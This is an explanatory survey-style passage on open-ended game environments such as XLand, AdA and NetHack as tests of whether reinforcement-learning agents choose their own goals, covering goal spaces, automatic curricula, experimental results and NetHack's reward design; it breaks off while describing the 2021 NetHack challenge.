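# Open-ended game worlds as tests of whether AI agents can choose their own goals: XLand, NetHack, Minecraft and others

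## What it means for an agent to choose its own goals

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a program that observes an environment and acts in it. Researchers have used games as environments since the 1950s, and for most of that time they preferred games with a single fixed objective, such as winning or scoring points, which is set before play begins and which the player never changes. More recent work also uses games whose aims vary or that have no required aim. XLand, from the company DeepMind, is a collection of computer-generated three-dimensional worlds with billions of possible tasks. NetHack is a dungeon game in which an algorithm generates new levels each time. Minecraft is a sandbox game, meaning that it allows many activities and requires none of them. Researchers often call all three open-ended. In many experiments with such worlds, people chose the agent's goals at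 one stage or another, even though an agent that does well may appear to have learned to decide for itself what to do.

The rules of chess set the players' goal, while Minecraft leaves players to choose their own. Under Article 1 of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, each player aims to attack the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. A player who does this wins, and the game is a draw if neither player can possibly do it. A chess program therefore has to find moves but never has to choose a goal. A new Minecraft player starts in a landscape of blocks and can mine, farm, build or fight. The game has optional achievements and a dragon whose death brings up the closing credits, but play can continue indefinitely afterwards, and the rules don't rank killing the dragon above spending a year building a cathedral.

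### Goals and rewards

Much of the work on game-playing agents uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Its central part is the reward function, which turns states of the world into a number that training pushes the agent to increase. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) write this function as R(s, a, s′), the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these rewards over an episode, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, at most 1, for every step of delay. It receives the rewards but has no access to the function that produces them. For chess, the function can be as simple as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, as in *Goals and Rewards*, a set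 of online study notes on reinforcement learning.

A reward function suits one aim, so researchers who want one program to pursue many aims build a goal-conditioned agent, which receives a description of its current goal as an input and acts on it. The same agent in the same state may act differently if given a different description. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress. For example, the description might be the coordinates where a block should end up, and the function might give a reward of 1 once the block is within some small distance of them and 0 until then. This function is the success check, which decides whether the agent has reached the goal. A system's goal space is the set of all goals it can express. It may be as narrow as the positions in a maze or as wide as the sentences of a small language. In the standard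 version of the problem, engineers define the whole space in advance, including the rewards.

A goal-conditioned agent does not necessarily choose its own goals, since something still has to supply them. They can come from a person, a random draw, or an automatic curriculum, which is a procedure that chooses the agent's next task based on its progress so far. GoalGAN, one example in the survey, measures how often the agent reaches each goal, then trains a generator to produce goals of intermediate difficulty. A known weakness of this method is that it cannot distinguish a goal the agent has half learned from one that succeeds half the time because of luck in the environment. Some designers therefore track learning progress, the rate at which the agent's success on a goal is changing.

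Intrinsic motivation is reward computed from the agent's own learning or experience, such as a reward for novelty, instead of from an outside task. An agent can have this motivation without choosing goals. For example, an agent that earns reward whenever its predictions fail will seek out surprising places, but it may not represent anything it is trying to bring about. Colas and colleagues distinguish this curiosity, which concerns prediction, from motivation that concerns control, where the agent earns reward by achieving goals it has generated.

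A subgoal is a goal that an agent pursues because it serves another goal. In chess, winning a pawn is a subgoal. *Goals and Rewards* advises against rewarding it directly, because the program may then win pawns but lose the game. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one part of a program sets targets for another part in order to raise a reward that comes from outside. Because the reward is external, Colas and colleagues exclude such systems from the class that generates its own goals. A program with a fixed objective can thus keep devising subgoals, even ingenious ones, without choosing the objective they serve.

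### Two senses of "open-ended"

The variety in these worlds comes mostly from procedural generation. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes this as a method in which designers write rules that a program uses to create levels or environments automatically, instead of making each by hand. A small number of configuration variables determines each level. Cobbe and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built sixteen games this way. Their algorithms vary the layout of a level, the look of its objects, and where and when creatures appear, so the supply of levels is close to infinite. This variety was meant to stop agents from memorising a handful of levels, and it does that well, but it does not let agents choose their own goals.

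A large number of worlds also does not guarantee much difference between them. *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016) retells the game designer Kate Compton's comparison to 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal. The oats in each bowl are arranged uniquely, but nobody eating them will care about the differences.

"Open-ended" can also describe an agent that keeps producing new goals. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces both uses of the term. Some researchers look for environments that keep posing new problems, while others, in work that grew out of robotics and developmental psychology, look for agents that keep acquiring skills their programmers did not specify. The paper's definition covers both. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process generates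 something the observer considers new, such as a level, a behaviour or a goal. Because this condition applies again after each new item, the process must generate infinitely many distinct items, so an agent with a finite list of goals cannot qualify.

Sigaud and colleagues admit that an agent can keep generating new goals forever without the result being interesting. For example, its goals could be to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. They see two ways to exclude such cases. A more demanding observer could require the goals to be interestingly new, or the process could be required to invent new goal spaces as well as new goals within them.

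The first sense does not imply the second. If an agent has to find a coin and an algorithm builds a new landscape for every attempt, the agent could see a million landscapes and still have only one goal. Goals can also vary in a world that hardly changes. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) put people into a simulated child's bedroom and asked each of them to invent a single-player game. The room came in three versions, which differed only in how many toys and other objects they held. The researchers kept 98 games and broke them down into their building blocks. Half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once.

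Another definition of open-endedness matches neither of these senses. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if the things it produces are novel and learnable to an observer. Novel means that, for an observer whose knowledge stops at some moment, there is always a less predictable product still to come. Learnable means that an observer who has seen more of the history can better predict a given later product. Random static on a television is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, it never becomes less predictable. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, is open-ended, because its successive versions kept finding play that surprised experts, and experts could improve by studying it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended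 AI* (2025) adopts the same definition. The definition is usable, but it doesn't tell us whether a system chooses its own goals, since AlphaGo's aim throughout training was to win at Go.

Evidence from generated worlds also suggests that endless variety may not produce endless learning. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained on XLand2, a version of XLand with 25 billion task variants, and report that novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to limits in the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. *Autoverse* (2024), which introduced a system for generating games with varied rules, stated more bluntly that learning in such environments at the time generally levelled off at a fairly low level.

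### Goals from outside, from inside, and in between

In the 2023 paper, Sigaud and colleagues define three kinds of open-ended agent by where their goals come from. An agent is extrinsic if the process that generates its goals lies outside it. It is autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if that process is fully internal. It is teachable if it has an internal goal generator that other agents can influence through demonstration, description, instruction or feedback. They add that an agent that generates its own goals is not necessarily open-ended, because it may keep drawing from the same limited set forever.

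These classes are useful, but "fully internal" is a strict requirement, and whether an agent meets it depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. Colas and colleagues use "autotelic" more loosely, for any agent that selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied the goal space and the reward functions. They illustrate the boundary problem with Agent57, which chooses at the start of each training episode how to weigh outside reward against intrinsic reward. Its creators presented the mechanism that makes this choice as separate from the agent. If the mechanism is counted as part of the agent, and the chosen weighting as a goal, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to its code. When a system's class depends on how the system is described, the class name alone is a poor guide to what the system does, and it is better to ask about its parts.

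### Four questions about any system

To judge whether an agent chooses its own goals, we can ask who defines the goal space, who picks the next goal, who checks whether the agent achieved it, and who sets the selection criterion, the rule or preference that puts one goal ahead of another.

The first three are close to distinctions that Colas and colleagues draw among the things an autotelic agent might learn: how to represent goals, which goals are valid, which to attempt, and how to reward itself. The fourth needs separate treatment because an agent can pick every one of its goals while following a rule that somebody else wrote. An agent that chooses goals for their middling difficulty, novelty or learning progress is following such a rule. It supplies the data, such as its record of successes and failures, but its designers decided how that data affects which goals it picks.

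The rules of chess define a goal space with one member, checkmate, so a player has no next goal to pick and needs no criterion for ranking final goals. The rules also define the success check, which anyone who knows them can apply to a position. Players choose only subgoals, such as attacking on the left or trading queens, and each plan, however original, is good or bad according to whether it helps to win. A player who decides to lose on purpose has chosen their own goal, but has stopped pursuing the objective set by the rules.

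When a child plays with a box of bricks, the manufacturer has already limited what the child can build by choosing the number and shape of the bricks. Gravity and the child's imagination limit it further, and a picture on the lid may narrow the choice again. Similarly, the adults in the experiment by Davidson and colleagues invented their own games, but the researchers required each game to suit one player, use only what was in the room and include a scoring system.

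Who picks a child's next goal depends on who else is present. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) takes from education research a distinction between free play, in which children discover things alone, direct instruction, in which a tutor sets each learning goal, and guided play, in which a tutor helps children get more from their own discoveries. The paper also describes tutoring in a block-building task. The child first plays freely with the blocks. The tutor then draws the child away from that play and towards a target construction, keeps the child's attention on it, and heads off frustration before the child gives up. The same child can therefore resemble an autotelic agent in free play, an extrinsic one under direct instruction, and a teachable one, between the two, in guided play.

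The success check is usually the child's own judgement. For some goals, it could be written down. Davidson and colleagues represent goals as small programs that take a record of someone's behaviour and return a score, and "stack as many blocks as possible" translates easily into a count. They concede that "I want to do well in school" is harder to translate, and the same would be true of a child's goal to build something beautiful. Children can also change the check in the middle of a game. If a tower falls over, for example, the child can say that it was always meant to be a ruin and count the goal as achieved.

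The remaining element is the selection criterion, which determines why a child builds a tower rather than a bridge. Yesterday's tower may have fallen, or an older brother may have built a higher one. No designer specified these preferences, although drives and emotions that the child did not choose surely influenced them. Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates new games by maximising a learned score for how human-like a game is, and people rated many of its games about as highly as games made by people. The score captures what people's goals look like, but the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out any higher-level objective that might guide the choice, such as curiosity, novelty or learning progress.

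Skill at reaching given goals is not direct evidence of skill at choosing them. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes a language model agent, a program in which a large language model decides what to do, usually through text or code, that was better at completing tasks than at choosing them. When left to set its own tasks in a directory of files, the agent solved them very well, but it chose to make a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. It sometimes set itself the same task again because it had not recorded finishing it. A test that assigned the agent's goals would have missed these problems. The model was small and the study qualitative, so the results are poor evidence of how well the far stronger agents of late 2026 would choose goals.

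## XLand: a vast range of goals, each handed to the agent

In XLand, agents became competent at an enormous range of goals without choosing any of them. DeepMind built XLand because earlier game-playing programs learned one game at a time. AlphaZero, for example, beat the strongest programs at chess, shogi and Go, but needed separate training for each. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on games that an algorithm kept generating, then tested them on games they had never played.

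In Sigaud and colleagues' terms, the XLand agent is extrinsic because its goals come from outside. This label omits that the choice of training tasks depends on the agent's performance, and that part of the agent's neural network compares different ways to earn reward and picks between them.

### Worlds, games and tasks

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of the other players (co-players). The world is the starting arrangement of a walled three-dimensional arena, with floors at several heights, ramps, movable objects and up to three players. The objects are black, purple or yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids or slabs. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started. An algorithm lays out the floor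 tiles under rules that keep the arena connected, and Stooke and colleagues estimate that a grid of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

The players' goals together make up a game, and the same goal can require quite different behaviour from one task to the next. Suppose two players each have the goal of holding a purple or a yellow sphere. In an open arena, each should walk to the nearer sphere. If the other player runs off with the purple sphere, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the other player tags on sight, the agent may have to stay hidden or tag first. The designers could therefore create a wide variety of problems from a fairly small vocabulary of goals.

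### The goal language

Every goal consists of simple conditions built from four relations: near, on, see and hold. In the simulator, two things are near each other if they are at most one metre apart, and something is on a floor if it touches the upper surface. A player sees whatever appears in its field of view and holds an object with a beam. The team applied these relations to nine objects (every colour of cube, sphere and pyramid), two player labels ("me" and "opponent") and five floor colours, which gave 212 distinct conditions. A goal can also require that a condition be false.

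A goal is a list of options, and each option is a set of conditions. The agent satisfies an option when all its conditions hold at once, and satisfies the goal when at least one option holds. Write φᵢⱼ(s) for condition j of option i, with the value 1 if it holds in state s and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

The minimum over an option's conditions is 1 only if they all hold, and the maximum over the options is 1 if any option is met. Take the goal "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it". An agent that stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere, looking at an empty-handed opponent, fails the first option because it isn't holding the purple sphere. It meets all three conditions of the second option, so the reward is 1.

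The player receives this reward at every step in which its goal is satisfied, so it gets more reward by reaching the goal early and keeping it satisfied. A game lasts 900 steps, about two minutes. The agent is trained to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over those steps, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

In hide and seek, each player's goal is a single condition. The seeker's is see(me, opponent), and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)). Exactly one of these holds at any step, so one player earns 1 and the other earns 0. If the seeker keeps the hider in view for 300 of the 900 steps, the seeker's score before discounting is 300 and the hider's is 600. Neither goal refers to running, ramps or walls, so an agent playing the hider has to learn to put something solid between itself and the seeker.

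Stooke and colleagues calculate that 200 conditions, with three conditions to an option and three options to a goal, give more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. They count goals as the same if they reward the same situations. For instance, "see a purple sphere or don't see a purple sphere" and "hold a yellow cube or don't hold a yellow cube" count as one goal because both are always satisfied. The calculation assumes that a player can bring about each condition independently of the others.

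Despite these numbers, the language cannot express some simple goals. Reward depends only on the present state, so no goal can require the agent to do things in a certain order, such as touching every floor in turn. Nor can a goal be to get as much of something as possible, since each step earns 0 or 1. A tower of blocks would also be hard to specify, because "on" relates things only to floors and there is no condition for one block resting on another. The designers fixed the whole goal space when they chose the relations and the rule for combining them, and the same rule provided the test for success.

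### What the agent receives

At each step the agent receives a small colour image of the arena from its own position, its acceleration, some information about anything it is holding, its last action, and an encoding of its goal. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or its own reward. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, and a component used only for learning takes the last reward as an input, but the part of the network that chooses actions never receives it. During a game, the agent therefore has to work out from the image whether it has reached its goal.

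A puzzle with three cubes tested this ability. The agent had to put the black and yellow cubes near the purple one while keeping them apart from each other. The solution is a line with purple in the middle. The agent began by bringing all the cubes together, turned to look at them, and moved them again. It repeated this until, about 50 seconds in, it happened on an arrangement that worked, looked at it, and stopped moving the cubes. Stooke and colleagues interpret this as a general fallback for problems that the agent cannot solve straight away, in which it rearranges things until it recognises success.

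One episode could be luck, but the team also found signs of this recognition inside the network. They could tell from its internal activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80% (guessing would give 50%). The agent had learned to check whether it was meeting its goal, although it did not choose that goal.

### How the system picks training tasks

The designers' preferences affect training before any agent has played. In a fully competitive game, the two players can never earn reward at the same moment. Drawing both players' goals at random almost never produced such a game, so the team wrote a search procedure that edits a random game, for example by negating a condition or copying an option from one player to the other, until it is close to a chosen level of competitiveness and balance. To select worlds, the team trained a separate agent to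 find a single object and kept the worlds in which it succeeded at least once in 100 attempts but in fewer than half of them.

Most of the tasks that come out of these generators would still teach a given agent little, because it would either fail completely or succeed with no effort. The system therefore tries out each proposed task first. It runs the agent for ten episodes and compares the results with ten episodes from a control player that acts at random. The task enters training only if it passes three filters, which the paper illustrates with these thresholds on the scale of 0 to 900:

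- The task must not be too easy. The agent's probability of scoring above 450 must be under 0.1, so one such score in ten episodes is enough to reject the task.
- The task must not be too hard. The agent's probability of beating the control player by more than 2 points must be above 0.9, so it has to do so in all ten episodes.
- Random behaviour must not be enough. The control player's average score must be under 5.

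The remaining tasks are ones the agent can already do a little but not yet well. Stooke and colleagues call this automatic curriculum "dynamic task generation".

The thresholds that work best early in training may work poorly later, so the team adjusted them through population-based training. Several agents train at the same time, each with its own thresholds, and the system periodically compares the agents. If one is clearly better than another, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly alters some of the copied settings, for example by multiplying or dividing a threshold by 1.2. Thresholds that produce good agents therefore spread through the population.

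This comparison requires a definition of "better". A plain average would have been misleading, because a perfect player might earn 800 points in one game and 20 in another. The team divided an agent's score in each game by an estimate of the best obtainable score, which they computed from the agents trained so far. They then took percentiles of these normalised scores. A 10th percentile of 80%, for example, means that the agent reaches at least 80% of the reference score in nine games out of ten. To replace another agent in the later stages of training, an agent had to do at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and slightly better overall. The team ignored everything above the 50th percentile, so an agent that did very well at 40% of the games and failed at the rest would rank below one that was passable at nearly all of them.

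This preference for breadth, the system's top-level selection criterion, determines which agents survive, and therefore which thresholds survive and which goals the agents practise. The agent contributes only its record of scores. As training went on, the tasks that passed the filters involved stronger co-players, more competition and fewer options per goal. Stooke and colleagues call these trends emergent, since nobody programmed them directly, but they also state that "there is no direct control given to the agent" over any of these properties.

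### Self reward-play and the five generations

An untrained agent in XLand rarely satisfies any goal, so it has little to learn from. Ordinary reward also makes the agent cautious. It doesn't see its reward, so it might be in a rewarding state without knowing it, and moving an object could reduce its reward from 1 to 0.

The team's answer was self reward-play, which rewards the agent for reaching its goal and then for undoing it. If the goal is to have the purple sphere near the black cube, the agent earns reward for bringing them together, then for separating them, and so on for the rest of the episode. Self reward-play replaces the reward rₜ with |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, which is 1 whenever the goal has just become satisfied or stopped being satisfied. The discount factor drops to 0 at each change, so the agent learns to make the next change as quickly as possible, without regard to later ones.

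Self reward-play resembles an agent setting itself challenges, and Stooke and colleagues compare it to a contest between two players who take turns, with the same agent playing both. But the current goal came from the task generator and the only possible next goal is its opposite, so the agent doesn't invent the challenges. The reward still comes from the outside task, though it is measured by its changes, and the agent earns nothing for novelty or for its own learning, so this isn't intrinsic motivation in the usual sense. An agent trained this way also has no reason to keep a goal satisfied, which ordinary XLand scoring requires.

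The team therefore used self reward-play only for the first two of the five generations of agents they trained in sequence. The last three used ordinary reward. From the second generation on, new agents spent their first four billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation, which also joined the pool of co-players. The system ranked agents in the first two generations by participation, the share of tasks in which an agent earns at least one step of reward, and in the last three by the percentile scores.

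### Results

After two generations, the best agent earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks, but its 10th percentile score was only 23% and its median 79%. By the fifth generation, the best agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks, with a 10th percentile score of 82% and a median of 112%. Scores can exceed 100% because they are measured against agents the team had trained earlier, not against perfect play.

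Nearly all of the remaining 5% of tasks were impossible for any player to solve. Some required the agent to make an opponent hold an object, which is impossible unless the opponent cooperates. Others required it to put the opponent on a particular floor, and in one task a rare physics fault had placed the necessary object out of reach. Excluding these tasks, the agent earned reward in every test task. Participation requires only one rewarded step out of 900, though, so the percentile scores are a better measure of competence.

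The test covered 11,746 tasks. None of their games or worlds had appeared in training, so the agent was not recalling games it had practised. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, a tiny share of the 10³⁷ possibilities. The good test scores are evidence that the agent had learned something general about the four relations and how they combine.

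The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them all out of training. The agent never earned any reward in six of them. In one of the six, Make Follow Easy, the co-player follows the agent, which has to lead it to a certain floor. The agent can't see the co-player's goal, so it had to experiment to discover that it was being followed, and it didn't. A person could solve this task, and so could the agent after 30 minutes of extra training on it. The paper's abstract says that the agent scored in every evaluation level that humans can solve, which is true of the generated test set but not of the handwritten one.

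To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team removed them and retrained. In a set-up like that of the third generation, they measured the 10th percentile score after 20 billion steps:

| Change to the method | Effect on the 10th percentile score |
|---|---|
| No population-based training | about 20% lower |
| Also a simpler network in place of the goal-attention module | about 30% lower again |
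| No dynamic task generation, with the rest kept | about 65% lower |

The dependence was even stronger early in training. After 16 billion steps, the full method reached 84% participation, while an agent with neither task filtering nor self reward-play learned nothing useful. At least among the alternatives tested, the selection of goals, which the agent did not control, therefore improved its abilities more than the design of its network did.

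### Where the agent does choose

A goal with several options leaves the agent to decide which one to pursue, and Stooke and colleagues built a part of the network, the goal-attention module, to handle that decision. The module relies on the fact that a player whose goal is "A or B" can always ignore B and pursue A alone, so the best achievable value of the whole goal is at least as high as that of any single option. In symbols, V*(g) ≥ maxᵢ V*(gᵢ), where V* is the expected reward under perfect play, g is the whole goal and gᵢ is option i.

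A memory network first summarises what the agent has seen so far, without any information about the goal. The module combines this summary with the whole goal, and separately with each option as if it were the only goal, and predicts how much reward the agent would collect by the end of the episode in each case. It then passes on a weighted blend of the corresponding internal states, giving much more weight to the one with the highest prediction. If that is one of the options, the agent acts mostly as if that option were its only goal. During training, a penalty keeps the estimate for the whole goal in line with the result. For goals with more than one option, the trained agent's estimates satisfied the inequality about 90% of the time.

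One recorded episode shows the module in operation. The goal had three options, two of which were to put a black pyramid on an orange floor and to put it near a yellow sphere. At first the agent could see the pyramid and the orange floor but not the sphere. The value predicted for the whole goal stayed close to the value for the floor option, and the agent picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the floor. About two and a half seconds in, it saw a yellow sphere. The value predicted for the sphere option rose sharply and passed the value for the floor option, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

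The paper's caption describes this episode as the agent "changing its mind", and its text describes the behaviour as a hint of intentional decisions. DeepMind was more careful in its public summary, saying that intentionality is difficult to pinpoint in such an environment and that much of the behaviour looks accidental, even though it occurs consistently. The record of predicted values makes this episode stronger evidence than the behaviour alone would be, because the predictions changed when the sphere appeared and the agent's course changed with them. A further analysis fits the same account, since the network's activity contained accurate information about the conditions in the option the agent was pursuing, but not about those in the other options.

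However, the agent chose only a subgoal. Both options satisfied the goal it had been given, and each gave a reward of 1 per step, with no extra reward for satisfying both at once. The agent's only reason to prefer spheres or orange floors was that one was likely to bring more steps of reward. In terms of the four questions, the designers wrote the options and the success check, and the agent picked between the options by expected reward, a criterion the designers had also fixed.

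The agent did not always choose well. The team made a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players hold coloured spheres and each colour beats one other. Against a co-player that always went for the yellow sphere, the right response was to pick up the purple one. The fourth-generation agent took a sphere more or less at random. The fifth-generation agent noticed the co-player holding the yellow sphere, stole it, and fended off attempts to take it back. This earned reward but took more effort than necessary. Neither agent deliberately sought out the purple sphere.

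### Changing the goal in mid-game

During training, the agent had one goal for the whole of each episode. To test the effect of changing the goal partway through, Stooke and colleagues took 500 tasks with single-condition goals and made the episodes 50% longer. The agent had one goal for the first third of the episode, and then the system replaced it with another. The other players stood still throughout. For comparison, the team ran the same tasks but wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode had begun. The scores were almost identical, so the earlier goal did not interfere with the later one.

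The network's design probably explains this. The memory network never receives the goal, which enters only at a later stage, so what it stores about the arena is equally usable for any goal. This flexibility is valuable in an agent that takes instructions, but it also shows how little the agent is committed to any particular goal. A person called away from a half-built tower may resent the interruption or come back to the tower later. The XLand agent has no mechanism for either, and once the input changes, nothing in the network continues to favour the old goal.

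Another experiment tested whether the agent had a preference that was not part of its goal. The agent could earn reward by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while its co-player wanted the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away and the agent could see all the floors from the start, so the only reason to choose purple was to stay out of the co-player's way. The team saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent at different points in its training and ran 1,000 episodes for every pairing, including each copy with itself.

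The more training the agents had, the more often they chose the purple sphere when playing against copies of themselves, although this did not necessarily raise their average score. They had never trained against these copies or on this game. A simpler explanation than a preference for peace is that contested objects had often lost the agent reward in other games, so its value predictions for such objects were lower. Less trained copies, which did not avoid conflict, earned less and less as their opponents' training increased, which also supports this explanation. All the episodes took place in a single world, so it is hard to tell how general the tendency is.

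In a related experiment with the game of chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training progressed but tended to dominate versions with much less training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a less capable partner. Under that explanation too, the agents were adapting to their co-players in how they pursued goals that the designers had set.

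### AdA: finding out the rules

DeepMind's next agent for these worlds, AdA (Adaptive Agent), had to find out how its world worked as well as how to reach its goal. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023) extended XLand into XLand 2.0 by adding production rules, which turn objects into other objects. Each rule has a condition and a list of products. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear. XLand 2.0 allows more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

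The system can hide these rules from the player in three ways. It can conceal everything about a rule except that it exists, conceal an object's identity wherever it occurs in the rules, or show the objects in a condition but not the relation between them that triggers the change. If the goal requires a purple cube and the arena has none, the agent has to find out how to make one. A wrong combination may destroy an object the agent needs. But the agent still receives an encoded goal as an input, as in the original XLand.

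AdA gets several attempts, or trials, at each task (between one and six in training). Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the arena resets but the agent keeps its memory. Unlike the earlier agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, so it can tell directly whether something worked. The network's weights don't change during these trials, so any improvement comes from what the agent has stored in memory. During training, it learns how to use a first trial to improve a later one.

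In its early trials at a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right one or reached a dead end. Once it had found the solution, it used later trials to collect the correct objects by shorter routes. With eight trials, its final score was close to that of a version trained specially on the test tasks. Bauer and colleagues call this behavior hypothesis-driven exploration, which seems fair as long as the hypotheses are about the rules. Bringing two objects together to see what happens is a subgoal that nobody gave the agent, but it is useful only because the result may help with the goal it was given.

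Training again depended on an automatic curriculum. The team first tried a version of the original filters in which the control player does nothing instead of acting at random. They also adapted prioritised level replay, which keeps an archive of tasks ranked by estimated regret, the gap between the agent's score and the score it could have got. A new task enters the archive only if its estimated regret is higher than the lowest already there, and the agent can return to an archived task for as long as the task's estimated regret stays high. Both methods produced much better agents than choosing tasks at random, and prioritised level replay did best, especially when the agent had many trials. The criterion for choosing tasks changed from a band of suitable scores to room for improvement, but the designers still set it.

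Bauer and colleagues found that agents trained on 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents trained on 200 million, particularly when the agents had larger networks. They also found that a pool of simple tasks can limit how much an agent gains from a larger network. Both results fit Hughes and colleagues' explanation of why AdA's novelty levels off.

The team gave 30 handwritten tasks to both AdA and human players. Both improved over repeated trials at a similar pace, and on most tasks AdA's improvement was at least as steep. Some of the human players reported lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in AdA's training. AdA solved some that people couldn't, probably because they required intricate control. The experimenters gave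 both sides their goals, so the comparison measured how quickly each learned to reach a goal and gave neither a chance to choose one.

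## NetHack: one way to win and many competing needs

Unlike XLand, which gave agents a new goal with each task, NetHack has had the same goal since it came out in 1987. Its players must still constantly decide what to do next, because fighting, eating, exploring and finding equipment all serve that goal but often conflict. This makes the game useful for studying how an agent chooses among subgoals. The choice depends heavily on how researchers measure success, and they have mostly rewarded agents for something other than winning.

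### The game

The player controls a hero in a dungeon, shown on screen as a map made of text characters. The only way to win is to descend through more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back to the surface, and then survive five extremely hard final levels to offer it to a god. Players call this "ascension" because the hero becomes a demigod, as Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) explain in *The NetHack Learning Environment*.

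Each game has a new dungeon, and the hero's role varies from the Valkyrie, a strong fighter, to the weak tourist. There are more than 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster. Death is permanent, so a player whose hero dies has to start a new game. An average successful game can last hundreds of thousands of turns, and a single mistake near the end can waste days of play. A revised version of *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that about 0.96% of the games on a public server in January 2024 ended in ascension.

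The hero also has to eat. Hunger passes through stages, from hungry to weak to fainting, and eventually kills. The hero can eat dead monsters, but old corpses rot and can be deadly. Exploring turns up more food and more monsters. In an emergency the hero can pray, and the god may cure starvation or severe wounds, but praying again too soon makes the god angry.

Küttler and colleagues give the example of Medusa's Island, which is surrounded by water and which the hero has to pass on the way down. Swimming rusts metal armour and wipes the writing from scrolls, and a sea monster may drag the hero under. Grease protects the armour, makes a bag waterproof and stops the monster from getting a grip. But a cursed can of grease coats the hero's hands, and the hero drops their weapon. Medusa's gaze kills instantly, so the hero needs a towel as a blindfold or a mirror to turn the gaze back on her. A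 player who knows all this may spend time many levels earlier looking for a towel, a subgoal whose purpose only becomes clear much later.

Players also set themselves goals in addition to winning. NetHack recognises voluntary restrictions called conducts, such as never wearing armour, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can.

### The NetHack Learning Environment

Küttler and colleagues turned NetHack into a research environment without changing how it plays. They would consider it solved only if an agent ascended ten times in a row, with random characters in dungeons it had never seen. They thought machine learning would not achieve this in the foreseeable future.

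A beginner would never earn a reward given only for ascension, so the environment came with seven smaller tasks, each with its own reward function. The agent could earn reward for:

- reaching the stairs to the next level
- reaching them with the hero's pet alongside
- finding and eating food
- collecting gold
- uncovering unexplored parts of the dungeon
- finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down
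- raising the score that the game itself keeps

In an ordinary game, most of these are subgoals that a player takes up and drops as the situation changes. When a researcher uses one as the reward function, it becomes the agent's fixed objective. An agent trained to collect gold has a reason to stay alive, because it can't collect more after its hero dies, but it has no reason to look for the Amulet.

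The researchers also tried adding an intrinsic reward with Random Network Distillation, in which one neural network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar situations, and the agent earns reward in proportion to the error. This can lead an agent across long stretches of the game where outside rewards are rare. The method is a form of curiosity, which Colas and colleagues distinguish from goal-setting. *Motif* (2023) took its extra reward from a language model's preferences between messages the game displays.

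Küttler and colleagues recommended comparing agents by the in-game score, which rises with depth, kills, gold and what the hero learns about magical items. They called it a sensible proxy for gradual progress but doubted that maximising it would be enough to win. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports an average score of 6.98 million points across 20,000 human wins, or "ascensions", although a player can win with as few as 12,200.

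However, a high score does not require progress. *MaestroMotif* (2024) points out that an agent can score very highly by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters. This strategy is safe and earns points steadily, so an agent rewarded for score would be right to prefer it to a dangerous descent, even though it never brings the hero closer to the Amulet.

### The 2021 challenge

This problem became visible in 2021, when the NeurIPS machine learning conference hosted a NetHack competition. Teams could write a program by hand, train a neural network or combine the two. The organisers controlled each game's starting character, so teams could not specialise in an easy role. They ranked entries by number of ascensions, then median in-game score, then mean score. Nobody ascended, so the median score decided the result.

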